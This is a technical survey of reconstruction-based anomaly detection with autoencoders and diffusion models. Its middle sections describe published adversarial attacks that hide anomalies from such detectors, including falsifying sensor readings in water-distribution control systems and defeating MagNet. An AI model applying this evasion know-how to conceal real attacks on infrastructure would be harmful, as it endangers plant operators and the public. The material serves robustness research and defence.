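Distance from a single mean fails as an anomaly score when normal codes form clusters. If they gather around −5 and 5, an anomaly with a code of 0 lies exactly at the mean and scores as more normal than any normal example. Measuring density in code space would help in that case, but Bouman and Heskes warn that an anomaly can have a code close to those of normal data. This can happen because the encoder maps many different images to the same code.

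### Searching for outliers that the network copies well

The normalized autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues puts back the constraint that plain autoencoders lack. It turns the reconstruction error $E(x)$ into a density,

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{\Omega}$$

where $T$ is a scale factor and $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal to one. Computing $\Omega$ is impractical, but training only needs the gradient of the average negative log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights $\theta$:

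$$\frac1T\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\nabla_\theta E(x')]\Big)$$

Each step down this gradient lowers the reconstruction error on training data and raises it on samples $x'$ from the model's own density. Sampling from that density finds inputs that the network reconstructs well. The gradient's two terms cancel when the model's samples match the training data.

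To find the samples, the method starts from a random code and moves it, with some added noise, towards codes whose decoded images the network reproduces well. It then refines the resulting image pixel by pixel. The AUROCs were:

| Normal data | Outliers | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine MNIST digits | The tenth digit (average) | 67.7% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 17.5% | 92.0% |
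| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 65.5% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | 65.0% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey images | 0.6% | 96.3% |

These gains are much larger than those reported for MemAE or pseudo-anomalies, though the tests differ. The gains depend heavily on the search. When Yoon and colleagues started it from training images, the average on held-out digits was 67.9%, no better than a plain autoencoder, because a short search never reached the distant regions. With 9 held out, skipping the initial training as an ordinary autoencoder reduced the AUROC from about 94% to 55%.

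The CMS Collaboration found two further problems when it applied the method to jets. First, training diverged. The training loss is the error on normal data minus the error on the samples, so the network can keep lowering it by increasing the error on the samples. Yoon and colleagues had added a penalty to prevent this. The CMS team instead changed the loss so that it was smallest when the two errors were equal. This made training stable, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the network began to reconstruct anomalies well again. This second problem did not show up in the loss, because the average errors on normal data and samples still matched.

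Their repair compares the positions of the samples and the training points instead of their reconstruction errors. It pairs samples with training points so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, and trains the network to reduce this distance, called the Wasserstein distance. The new version trained stably and detected the unusual jets at least as well as the earlier ones. It did equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, which suggests that a narrow code is unnecessary if training controls how the network behaves on inputs far from the training data.

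That result comes from inputs of only eight numbers. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance from $n$ samples can converge as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes 256 times as many samples for the jets and $2^{3072}$ times as many for a CIFAR-10 image. The CMS team suggest averaging the distance over one-dimensional projections, which avoids this problem, but they did not test this approach. They also expect contaminated training data to weaken the detector.

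For images, the limited search during training can still miss regions that a longer search would find. This may be why the generated house numbers described earlier nearly always fooled a normalized autoencoder.

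## Can an attacker lower the reconstruction error of an anomaly?

Some anomalies pass an autoencoder without any help, because the network happens to copy them well. Bouman and Heskes warn that attackers could exploit this deliberately. An attacker who starts from an anomaly $x$ that the detector would reject looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta\;\big\|(x+\delta)-g(e(x+\delta))\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta\in S\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in H$$

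Here $e$ and $g$ are the encoder and decoder, $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and $H$ is the set of inputs that still do what the attacker wants. PGD can keep the changes within $S$, and the attacker can stop as soon as the error drops below the detector's threshold. It is harder to check whether the changed input is still in $H$.

The linear autoencoder from the previous section shows why $H$ matters. Its error is the squared distance from the diagonal. Moving the anomaly (0.3, −0.3) to (0, 0) removes the error, but (0, 0) is the centre of the normal data, so the point is no longer anomalous. Moving (5.3, 4.7) the same distance to (5, 5) also removes the error, but the point still lies seven standard deviations from the centre. A test based only on the detector's decision counts both moves as successful attacks.

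In *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022) give a practical example in which an attacker cuts off a district's water by closing a valve, recorded as 0 in the data, and then alters the data to avoid detection. If the alteration sets the valve to 1, fully open, the detector accepts the data but the water is flowing again. The three most common measures of robustness do not distinguish this failure from a real success.

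The proposed remedy is to train several extra models and discard any altered sample that all of them classify as normal. With this remedy, fooling one detector on a simulated chemical plant required changing the original sample by about 60%, and fooling another required changing it by 111%. It is far from clear that a sample changed that much would still be an anomaly. But the remedy could also hide the worst attacks. If one change fools all the models, the method discards a dangerous sample as harmless, and the detector looks more robust than it is.

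The condition is easier to meet when the attacker falsifies measurements without altering the process. The plant can then operate abnormally while its reported readings look normal.

### False readings from a water network

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studied this situation in two water distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulation with 43 readings every 15 minutes, and WADI is a physical testbed in Singapore with 82 readings every second. The detector was an autoencoder that raised an alarm when its average error over a recent window passed a threshold. Without concealment, its recall (the share of anomalous moments it flagged) was 60% on BATADAL and 68% on WADI.

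The attacker could read and falsify what local controllers reported to the central monitoring system. Erba and colleagues compared three kinds of concealment. A replay attack repeats old normal readings and requires no knowledge of the detector. A white-box attacker knows the detector's errors and threshold and searches for false values that pass. A black-box attacker knows only that the detector reconstructs its input, and trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data to turn anomalous readings into ordinary-looking ones. The detector's recall was:

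| System | Readings the attacker could falsify | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| WADI | All | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| BATADAL | One controller's | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI | One controller's | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

An attacker who controls every reading can evade detection without machine learning by replaying readings recorded during normal operation. Replay is risky when the attacker controls only some of the readings, because the old values can contradict current ones from the other sensors. When Erba and colleagues replayed various subsets of BATADAL's 43 readings, these contradictions raised the average recall above 60% unless the attacker controlled about 40 or more. The white-box and black-box attacks avoid such contradictions. On WADI, changing four of the 82 readings reduced recall to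 12%.

When the black-box attacker was also limited to reading one controller's data, the detector's recall was 39% on BATADAL and 45% on WADI. The same attack worked against two other detectors the attacker had not seen, which had different network designs.

Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and caused five physical anomalies, lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four when nothing concealed them, and none when either the white-box or the black-box attack did. The attacks were fast enough to use live, since the black-box one took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings. But five anomalies are a small sample, and this attacker could change every reading. They also simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the plant's network. They point out that authenticating all sensor signals would eventually prevent such attacks, though it would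 somewhat hinder normal operations.

### How much does a failed attack prove?

Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, attacked another autoencoder on BATADAL data. They set no limit on the size of the changes and counted an attack as successful if the error fell below the threshold. PGD failed on 22.7% of the 407 anomalous samples when it could change all 51 input values, on 42.1% when it could change 13, and on 60.9% when it could change only one.

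An attacker who controlled a single value succeeded on 39% of samples, but the average change was only about five billionths on the normalised scale, so the detector was probably missing nearly all of those samples already. If so, an attacker who controlled all 51 values hid about 63% of the samples that the detector would otherwise have caught.

The 22.7% of attacks that failed don't prove that the detector is secure either. An attacker who can change everything without limit can always substitute a normal recording, and this kind of replay reduced recall to zero in tests by Erba and colleagues. PGD failed because it stopped making progress before the error was low enough.

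Flatscher and colleagues also tried two kinds of training meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes, but neither helped consistently. With all 51 values available, adversarial training raised the average change an attack needed from 0.012 to 0.022, but the share of failed attacks fell to 18.3%.

Some recent work looks for traces that the attack leaves. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes a test for PANDA, an attack that disguises malicious network traffic by changing only the timing of packets. The detector represents packets as images, with the timing in the first 32 columns. Disguised traffic's remaining reconstruction error is concentrated in those columns, while clean traffic's error is spread out, so the test rejects inputs with too large a share of error there. The test relies on knowing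 where PANDA makes its changes. An attacker who also altered other columns, or added the error share to the attack's objective, might avoid it.

### Searching for a better code

In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) altered anomalous sensor readings to lower their reconstruction error. They either tried random changes and kept those that helped, or followed the gradient. The readings came from WADI and from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, and the anomalies were staged physical attacks. The autoencoder was vulnerable, especially to the gradient attack.

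The approximate projection autoencoder (APAE), a defence against such attacks, starts from the encoder's code and adjusts it by gradient descent so that the decoder reproduces the input as closely as possible. It also divides the error on each feature by that feature's typical error, so that a few badly modelled features don't dominate the score.

The reasoning resembles the guarantee for ABS, the digit classifier that also searches for its codes. Suppose the search always found the best code, so that the score was the distance from the input to the nearest output the decoder can produce:

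$$s(x)=\min_z\|x-g(z)\|$$

As with ABS, the score can then change by at most the distance the input moves. If an anomaly scores 3 and the threshold is 1, the attacker has to move it at least 2 units. An ordinary encoder gives no such guarantee, because a tiny change in the input can produce a very different code.

The bound on hiding anomalies also holds for a plain autoencoder, so it isn't an advantage of searching for the best code. The autoencoder's reconstruction is one of the decoder's outputs, so its error is at least $s(x)$. An attacker who brings that error below 1 has also brought $s$ below 1, and so must have moved the anomaly at least 2 units. The search can still help by lowering the errors of normal inputs, which allows a stricter threshold. Its main benefit should be against false alarms, where an attacker changes a normal input so that the encoder gives it a poor code, even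 though the decoder could reproduce it well. In practice, gradient descent may also fail to find the best code.

### Rejecting altered images by their reconstruction error

Meng and Chen used reconstruction error to protect image classifiers in *MagNet* (2017). They trained autoencoders only on normal images, hoping the defence would work against any kind of attack. One or more autoencoders act as detectors and reject images with a large reconstruction error. Another autoencoder, the reformer, replaces each accepted image with its reconstruction before classification, which should remove changes too small to trigger the detectors. For CIFAR-10, MagNet also rejects an image if the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction differ too much.

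Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker knew the classifier and knew that MagNet was in use, but did not know the weights of its autoencoders. They did not claim that MagNet could withstand an attacker with full knowledge. MagNet picks its reformer at random from a collection to keep the weights secret.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that secrecy was not enough. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that the classifier would mislabel as a chosen class and that all their own detectors would accept. They set their detectors to reject 1% of normal images, ten times as many as the real ones, so that the images would have some margin. The attack then worked on the defender's autoencoders too:

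| Images | Defence | Success | Average length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

A change of length 0.45, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each colour value by about 2 levels out of 255. With MagNet in place, the attacker's changes had to be 50% longer, but they were still too small for most people to notice. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence first attack it with full knowledge of it, and that an attacker without the weights at least practise on a copy of the defence.

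This attack began with images that MagNet would have accepted, so it had to keep their reconstruction error low. It doesn't show how hard it is to lower an error that starts high.

### Raising the error is easier than lowering it

Reports of successful attacks on anomaly detectors often mix the two directions of attack. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) attacked detectors for data from satellites, a Mars rover and computer servers. Some of these detectors reconstruct recent measurements, while others predict the next ones and use the prediction error as the score. Changes of at most a tenth of a standard deviation reduced the performance of leading methods to as low as 0%.

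The attacker in the paper may want either to hide anomalies or to cause false alarms. In the paper's example, the attack made a detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute uses for its KOMPSAT-5 satellite classify the entire input as anomalous. Only 1% of the satellite data are anomalies, so a detector that flags everything catches all of them but has an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, of about 2%. An F1 score near zero can therefore result from false alarms alone, even if the attack hides no anomalies.

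Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on one class at a time and used PGD to raise its reconstruction error for normal images and lower it for anomalies. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 25 levels, the AUROC fell from 96.4% to 5.1% when they attacked both kinds of image. It fell to 16.7% when they attacked only the normal images, but only to 93.9% when they attacked only the anomalies.

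The bound on $s(x)$ suggests why. An attacker hiding an anomaly has to move it most of the way to the nearest image the decoder can produce, while one causing a false alarm only has to change the encoder's output enough that the decoder produces something far from the input. Someone smuggling a forbidden object past a detector can't alter other people's normal images, so 93.9% is the relevant figure for that case and 5.1% is far too pessimistic.

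Results on more varied images are less reassuring. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder barely beat chance even before the attack, with an AUROC of 55.0%. Attacking only the anomalies reduced this to 33.2%, even though the limit was just 8 levels.

Some attackers only need to raise the reconstruction error, which is easier than lowering it. Certain detectors of AI-generated images treat a low error as a sign that an image is fake. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) raised the error of fake images with imperceptible changes, so that the detectors classified them as real. The attack significantly reduced the performance of three detectors on images from three recent generators, even when the images were later degraded in realistic ways. Images made to fool one detector tended to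 fool the others, since all three rely on the same principle.

### Training autoencoders on attacked images

Adversarial training normally requires labelled examples, and a novelty detector has no anomalies to train on. Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, attacked the normal images instead. For each training image $x$, they searched for a nearby image $x^*$ whose code was as far as possible from that of $x$. They then trained the network to minimise

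$$\|x-g(e(x^*))\|^2+\gamma\,\|e(x^*)-e(x)\|^2$$

The first term makes the network restore the clean image from the altered one. The second, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.1, keeps the two codes close together. The main aim was to detect ordinary anomalies better, on the theory that a stable code has to capture a digit's shape instead of fine detail that any image might share. Across the ten MNIST digits, the AUROC on unaltered images averaged 97.5%, compared with 95.9% for the same network trained to remove random noise.

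Salehi and colleagues tested robustness only with 8 as the normal digit. Their detector's AUROC was 92.4% without an attack. PGD on the reconstruction error reduced the AUROC to 86% with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel and to 76% with changes of up to 0.1. At the same limits, an earlier detector's AUROC fell to 56% and 17%. The attack targeted the detector's own score, but it altered only the normal images, and its changes were at most half the size of those used in training.

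They came closer to testing the other direction when they started from random noise and followed the gradient towards lower reconstruction error. The resulting images looked much more like 8s than those from the network trained on random noise. This result is encouraging, but they report no detection rates for these images.

Lo and colleagues found that ARAE chooses its training examples with a weak attack, which changes the autoencoder's code as much as possible. Against an undefended autoencoder on MNIST, this attack reduced the AUROC only to 77.3%, whereas attacking the reconstruction error directly reduced it to 5.1%. When they retested ARAE on their own network design and attacked both normal images and anomalies, its average AUROC over the ten digits fell from 96.5% to 13.3%.

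Lo and colleagues' defence, PrincipaLS, severely restricts the code. Their encoder describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid with a long list of numbers. PrincipaLS replaces every list with a multiple of a single learned list, which leaves 16 numbers per image, and then approximates these 16 with a combination of eight learned patterns. The learned list and patterns come from normal data, so a network trained on 8s tends to turn any input into an 8. An anomaly then keeps a large error, and an attacker has little room to influence the code. They combined PrincipaLS with adversarial training on normal images altered to raise their reconstruction error.

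The table gives AUROCs, with both normal images and anomalies under attack by PGD:

| Data and largest change, in levels | Plain, clean | Plain, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | APAE, attacked | PrincipaLS, clean | PrincipaLS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 | 96.4% | 5.1% | 35.7% | 10.4% | 97.3% | 70.6% |
| FashionMNIST, 16 | 89.2% | 8.8% | 36.8% | 17.4% | 90.9% | 61.3% |
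| CIFAR-10, 8 | 55.0% | 3.4% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 57.7% | 24.6% |
| Product defects, 2 | 66.7% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 63.8% | 24.3% |
| Surveillance video, 8 | 52.3% | 3.4% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 49.8% | 22.3% |

PrincipaLS did best on every data set, but it beat chance only on the digits and the clothing. APAE did much worse than its bound would suggest, though Goodge and colleagues had designed it for sensor data and tested it only on altered anomalies.

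On MNIST, hardening the detector against false alarms made anomalies easier to hide, as the earlier Gaussian example suggested it might. When Lo and colleagues attacked only the anomalies, the AUROC was 93.9% for the plain autoencoder, 88.1% with PrincipaLS and 75.3% after adversarial training. They explain that training on altered normal images makes a network too specialised in those images. On CIFAR-10, PrincipaLS did better than the plain autoencoder under the same attack, at 40.7% against 33.2%. Someone worried mainly about disguised anomalies might still do better with no defence on simple data.

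The PGD attacks on PrincipaLS computed gradients through the whole defence and were not simply transferred from an undefended network. Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks for PrincipaLS. One searched for images whose codes PrincipaLS would hardly change, and the other pushed the restricted code away from that of the original image. Both were weaker than plain PGD, and they became weaker as the weight on the extra goal increased.

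Lo and colleagues conclude that a stronger attack is hard to find even with full knowledge of the defence. The evidence for this is weak, because adding a second, competing goal often makes an attack less effective. Deep Bayes also withstood an attack that combined two goals, but was then broken by a simpler one. The robustness of PrincipaLS also depends on how uniform the normal data are. When the normal class consisted of two digits, 0 and 2, its AUROC fell from 95.4% on clean images to 41.2% under attack.

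## How do diffusion models score novelty, and where do the scores fail?

The user of a diffusion model can choose how much noise to add to each new image, whereas an autoencoder's bottleneck is fixed once training ends. Researchers have built detectors that use the likelihood the model assigns to an image, how well it restores a damaged version, or how its denoising behaves near the image.

### Two ways to calculate a likelihood

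The variational bound sums the model's noise-prediction errors over all noise levels, with a weight for each level:

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;C-\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_k,k)\|^2$$

The noise schedule determines the weights $w_k$, and $C$ is nearly the same for every image.

The other route, which the score-based classifier described earlier also took, uses the score function $s_k(x)=\nabla\log p_k(x)$, where $p_k$ is the density of images with noise at level $k$. The model supplies the score, because the score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed and its scale adjusted. If an image moves with the velocity

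$$v_k(x)=f_kx-\tfrac12g_k^2\,s_k(x)$$

where $f_k$ and $g_k$ come from the noise schedule, it turns into Gaussian noise along a fixed path. This is the probability-flow equation. The log-likelihood is the log-density of the endpoint plus a volume term, which adds up how fast neighbouring images spread apart along the way:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_K(x_K)+\int_0^K\nabla\cdot v_k(x_k)\,dk$$

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) compared the two calculations on images generated by CIFAR-10 models, and the results correlated strongly.

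Diffusion likelihood fails on SVHN as flow likelihood does, and subtracting file size, as Serrà and colleagues proposed, doesn't reliably fix it. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lists results in which this correction raised the AUROC from 9.1% to 92.1% when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and SVHN the outliers, but cut it from 99.0% to 8.0% when the two were swapped.

### Cartoons, blurred faces and blank images

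Karczewski and colleagues went looking for the images that diffusion models rate as most likely. An ordinary sampler starts from noise and alternates between removing noise and adding a little fresh noise. Theirs does the same down to a chosen level, then stops adding noise and follows the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dk}=f_ky-g_k^2\,s_k(y)$$

back to a clean image. If the data were Gaussian, this would lead to the most probable clean image that could lie behind the noisy one. For photographs it is an approximation, but it works well. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared its output with 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image. At every noise level they tried, all 512 had lower likelihoods.

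The high-likelihood images were blank when the sampler stopped adding noise early, while the image was still very noisy. They were cartoon-like drawings when it stopped at a moderate noise level, and blurred pictures when it stopped late. The models were trained on photographs of faces, churches and ImageNet objects, with no cartoons among them. The high-likelihood images are extreme cases of high density with very little probability mass, since an ordinary sampler practically never produces them.

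They also blurred 256-by-256-pixel photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it further. The correlation between likelihood and the size of the image's PNG file had a magnitude of 0.97, as the compression account of likelihood predicts. Six sevenths of the 1,344 images in that comparison were blurred, so the relationship is probably weaker among unblurred photographs.

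It is less clear whether a likelihood detector would accept a cartoon drawn by a person, because the model itself generated the cartoons in this experiment.

### Restoring an image after adding noise

A restoration score avoids likelihood altogether. The basic version has three steps:

1. Choose a noise level and add that much noise to the image.
2. Run the model's denoising steps from that level back to a clean image.
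3. Measure the distance between the result and the original.

The choice in the first step matters most. Suppose normal inputs are single numbers in two clusters, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the outlier is 0. A perfect model restores a noisy number by drawing at random from the clean numbers that could have produced it, in proportion to their probability. The root-mean-square distance between input and restoration is then:

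| Standard deviation of the noise | Normal inputs | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| So large that no trace of the input remains | 7.2 | 5.1 |

With very little noise, normal inputs and the outlier both come back almost unchanged. With moderate noise, the model pulls the outlier towards one of the clusters, while normal inputs stay in theirs. With overwhelming noise, the model draws a new normal number regardless of the input. Half the time it puts a normal input in the wrong cluster, about ten units away, whereas the outlier is about five units from either cluster, so the score ranks the outlier as more normal than the normal input.

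Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, saw similar stages in a house-number model with 1,000 noise levels. Reconstructions of outliers began to look different from the originals at about level 100 and looked almost nothing like them by level 400. Reconstructions of normal images stayed recognisable up to level 500 or 600. Above about level 700, the model mostly produced new house numbers, whatever the input.

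No single noise level suits all data. When Graham and colleagues scored images by pixel error alone, moving from level 250 to 500 raised the AUROC from 37.8% to 51.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but lowered it from 90.4% to 74.8% for SVHN against CIFAR-10. They therefore restored each image from 100 different levels and measured the distance between each restoration and the original. They calculated how many standard deviations each distance was from the mean for held-out normal images at the same level, then averaged the results. A fast sampler reduced the number of network evaluations per image from 50,500 to 5,050.

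They measured distance in two ways, by pixel error and by LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained image classifier computes from the two pictures. The choice had a large effect:

| Normal data | Outliers | Pixel error | LPIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2% | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 70.3% | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.7% | 87.5% | 99.6% |
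| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 92.4% | 95.4% | 97.4% |

The CIFAR-10 model tended to have slightly lower pixel error when restoring house numbers than when restoring photographs. Its success in telling the two apart depends on LPIPS, which uses a classifier trained on a large collection of other images. The combined score reached an AUROC of only 63.2% on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, though that still beat the likelihood and autoencoder methods in the same test. It did much better on six kinds of medical scan, with an AUROC of at least 99.3% for each kind against the others.

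A single denoising step takes far less compute than a full restoration. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the error of one such step to flag unfamiliar actions when a control system learns from recorded data.

### Hiding part of the image

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) hides part of a picture and has the model fill the gap, instead of adding noise to the whole picture and restoring it. The hidden part starts as pure noise. After each denoising step, the method overwrites the visible part with the original image at the matching noise level, so the new content has to fit its surroundings. A model trained on faces should fill a gap in a face correctly but fill one in a fire hydrant badly.

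The size of the mask has the same effect as the amount of noise. If the mask hides almost nothing, every image comes back intact, but if it hides the whole image, the model generates a new normal image that may look nothing like the original, even when the original was normal.

Liu and colleagues chose a checkerboard of 8 by 8 patches with every second patch hidden. They swap the hidden and visible patches on each attempt, so two attempts cover the whole image. Results vary by chance from one attempt to the next, so the score is the median LPIPS distance over ten attempts. With a model of faces and 100 images from each source, even a single attempt gave an AUROC of 99.1% against ImageNet photographs.

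### Measuring the score function and the denoising path

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, by Heng, Thiery and Soh, introduces DiffPath, which follows the probability-flow path from an image to noise and measures how quickly the path changes and how sharply it bends. This method doesn't require a restored image. Ten network evaluations are enough, but they must run one after another.

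SCOPED examines the score function at one or two noise levels. It compares the squared length of the score with the curvature of the log-density:

$$T(x)=\frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{\kappa(x)},\qquad \kappa(x)=-\nabla\cdot s(x)$$

The numerator and denominator have the same average over samples from the density, so $T$ should be near 1 for a typical sample. For a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the score is $-x/\sigma^2$ and the curvature is $d/\sigma^2$, which gives

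$$T(x)=\frac{\|x\|^2}{d\sigma^2}$$

In the 784-dimensional standard Gaussian discussed earlier, typical samples have a $T$ close to 1, and the densest point, at the origin, has a $T$ of 0. The test therefore detects an input that is too probable. Like the typicality test, however, it misses the point whose coordinates all equal 1, which has a $T$ of exactly 1.

Calculating the curvature directly would require the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. Barkley and colleagues instead estimate it by moving the image in a random direction and measuring how much the score changes along that direction. The estimate is correct on average and requires about one extra network evaluation.

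The values of $T$ differ between data sets and noise levels, so SCOPED estimates which values are normal from data instead of assuming that 1 is. It calculates $T$ for normal images at noise levels 1 and 300 out of 1,000 and fits a smooth density to the values at each level. It then scores a new image at each level by how rare its $T$ is, and keeps the score that indicates greater novelty.

In the image tests, DiffPath and SCOPED both used one model trained on CelebA faces, whatever the normal data were. The argument that $T$ should be near 1 doesn't apply here, because CIFAR-10 photographs are not samples from a density of faces. The detector can still work if a face model responds consistently to CIFAR-10 photographs and differently to other images, but whether it does has to be tested.

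Barkley and colleagues compared all these approaches, using Heng and colleagues' figures for the earlier methods. "Noise" is Graham and colleagues' method, and "mask" is Liu and colleagues'. The evaluation count for SCOPED includes the curvature estimates.

| Normal data | Outliers | Likelihood | Noise | Mask | DiffPath | SCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1% | 39.0% | 99.2% | 91.0% | 81.4% |
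| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 57.4% | 65.9% | 55.7% | 89.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 53.6% | 60.4% | 59.0% | 47.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 10.5% | 63.6% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Average of nine pairs | | 65.2% | 74.2% | 86.8% | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| Network evaluations | | 1,000 | 350 | 10,000 | 10 | 4 |

DiffPath and SCOPED did much better than likelihood with a tiny fraction of the computation, but every method had trouble telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. SCOPED would have reached 76.8% on that pair with the best single noise level, but identifying that level would have required seeing the outliers.

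### When outliers are easier to restore

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain why restoration error can rank outliers as more normal than normal images. Let $D_p$ be the best possible one-step denoiser for normal images and $D_q$ the best one for outliers, and let $V_p$ and $V_q$ be the average squared errors each makes on its own kind of image. If a detector uses $D_p$ for everything, the average error on outliers minus the average error on normal images is

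$$\Delta=(V_q-V_p)+\mathbb{E}_q\|D_p(x_k)-D_q(x_k)\|^2$$

The last term is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser and is never negative. The first term is negative whenever the outliers are easier to denoise than the inliers, with each denoised by its own best denoiser. If that difference is large enough, it outweighs the penalty. The identity for likelihoods has the same structure, with entropy in place of denoising difficulty and KL divergence in place of the penalty.

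Javid and colleagues estimated both terms with trained denoisers, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as normal data and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as outliers. The penalty cancelled only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage. Restoration error alone gave AUROCs of 14.8% and 12.2% on these two pairs, so it would usually have ranked a house number as more normal than a CIFAR image.

This can happen even if the normal data are no more complicated than the outliers. In the example with clusters at −5 and 5, heavy noise hides which cluster a number came from. A one-step denoiser minimises its average error by predicting the midpoint, 0. It therefore restores the outlier perfectly and gets normal inputs wrong by about 5. Javid and colleagues prove a version of this for normal data on two parallel sheets with outliers halfway between them.

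The ambiguity is still detectable, though. Near the midpoint, a small change in the noisy input sharply changes the odds between the two clusters, so the network should be more sensitive there. To measure this sensitivity, DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the features in one intermediate layer change, and adds up the strength of the three strongest patterns of change. It uses an intermediate layer because later layers can weaken the signal before it reaches the output.

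DUO chooses its settings without using any outliers. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates normal images from rotated and upside-down copies of them, and keeps the three noise levels at which the sensitivity of normal images varies least. It then uses 500 normal images to put sensitivity and restoration error on a common scale, and takes a weighted average of the two. The weight depends on how strongly each responds to those altered copies.

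Over 12 pairs of data sets, DUO's AUROC averaged 89.7%. Restoration error alone averaged 70.4% and sensitivity alone 85.6%. The strongest earlier method, EigenScore, reached 83.8%. It measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image, and takes about 9.5 seconds per image compared with DUO's 0.28. The table gives the average and the pairs that best show the differences:

| Normal data | Outliers | Noise | Mask | DiffPath | SCOPED | EigenScore | DUO |
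|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 82.1% | 72.9% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 61.8% | 60.1% | 55.4% | 55.3% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.0% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 58.2% | 66.1% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 44.6% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 49.6% | 59.5% | 88.7% | 82.1% | 42.7% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.6% | 87.2% | 32.8% | 93.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
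| Average of 12 pairs | | 81.7% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 83.8% | 89.7% |

### How stable are these comparisons?

The same methods get very different results in the two comparisons. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the noise method has an AUROC of 39.0% in one and 94.4% in the other, while Graham and colleagues reported 97.9%. The lowest figure is close to the 40.2% they got from pixel error alone, so a different distance measure might explain the gap. The AUROC for a diffusion model's plain likelihood also differs between the comparisons, at 9.1% and 54.5%.

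Part of the variation may come from how researchers prepare the images. Barkley and colleagues shrink the images in the sharper of two data sets to match the other and then enlarge both sets, so that a detector can't tell them apart by a difference in blur. The comparison in *DUO* uses different diffusion models for most methods and tests 500 images from each source. A lead of a few points in either table is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

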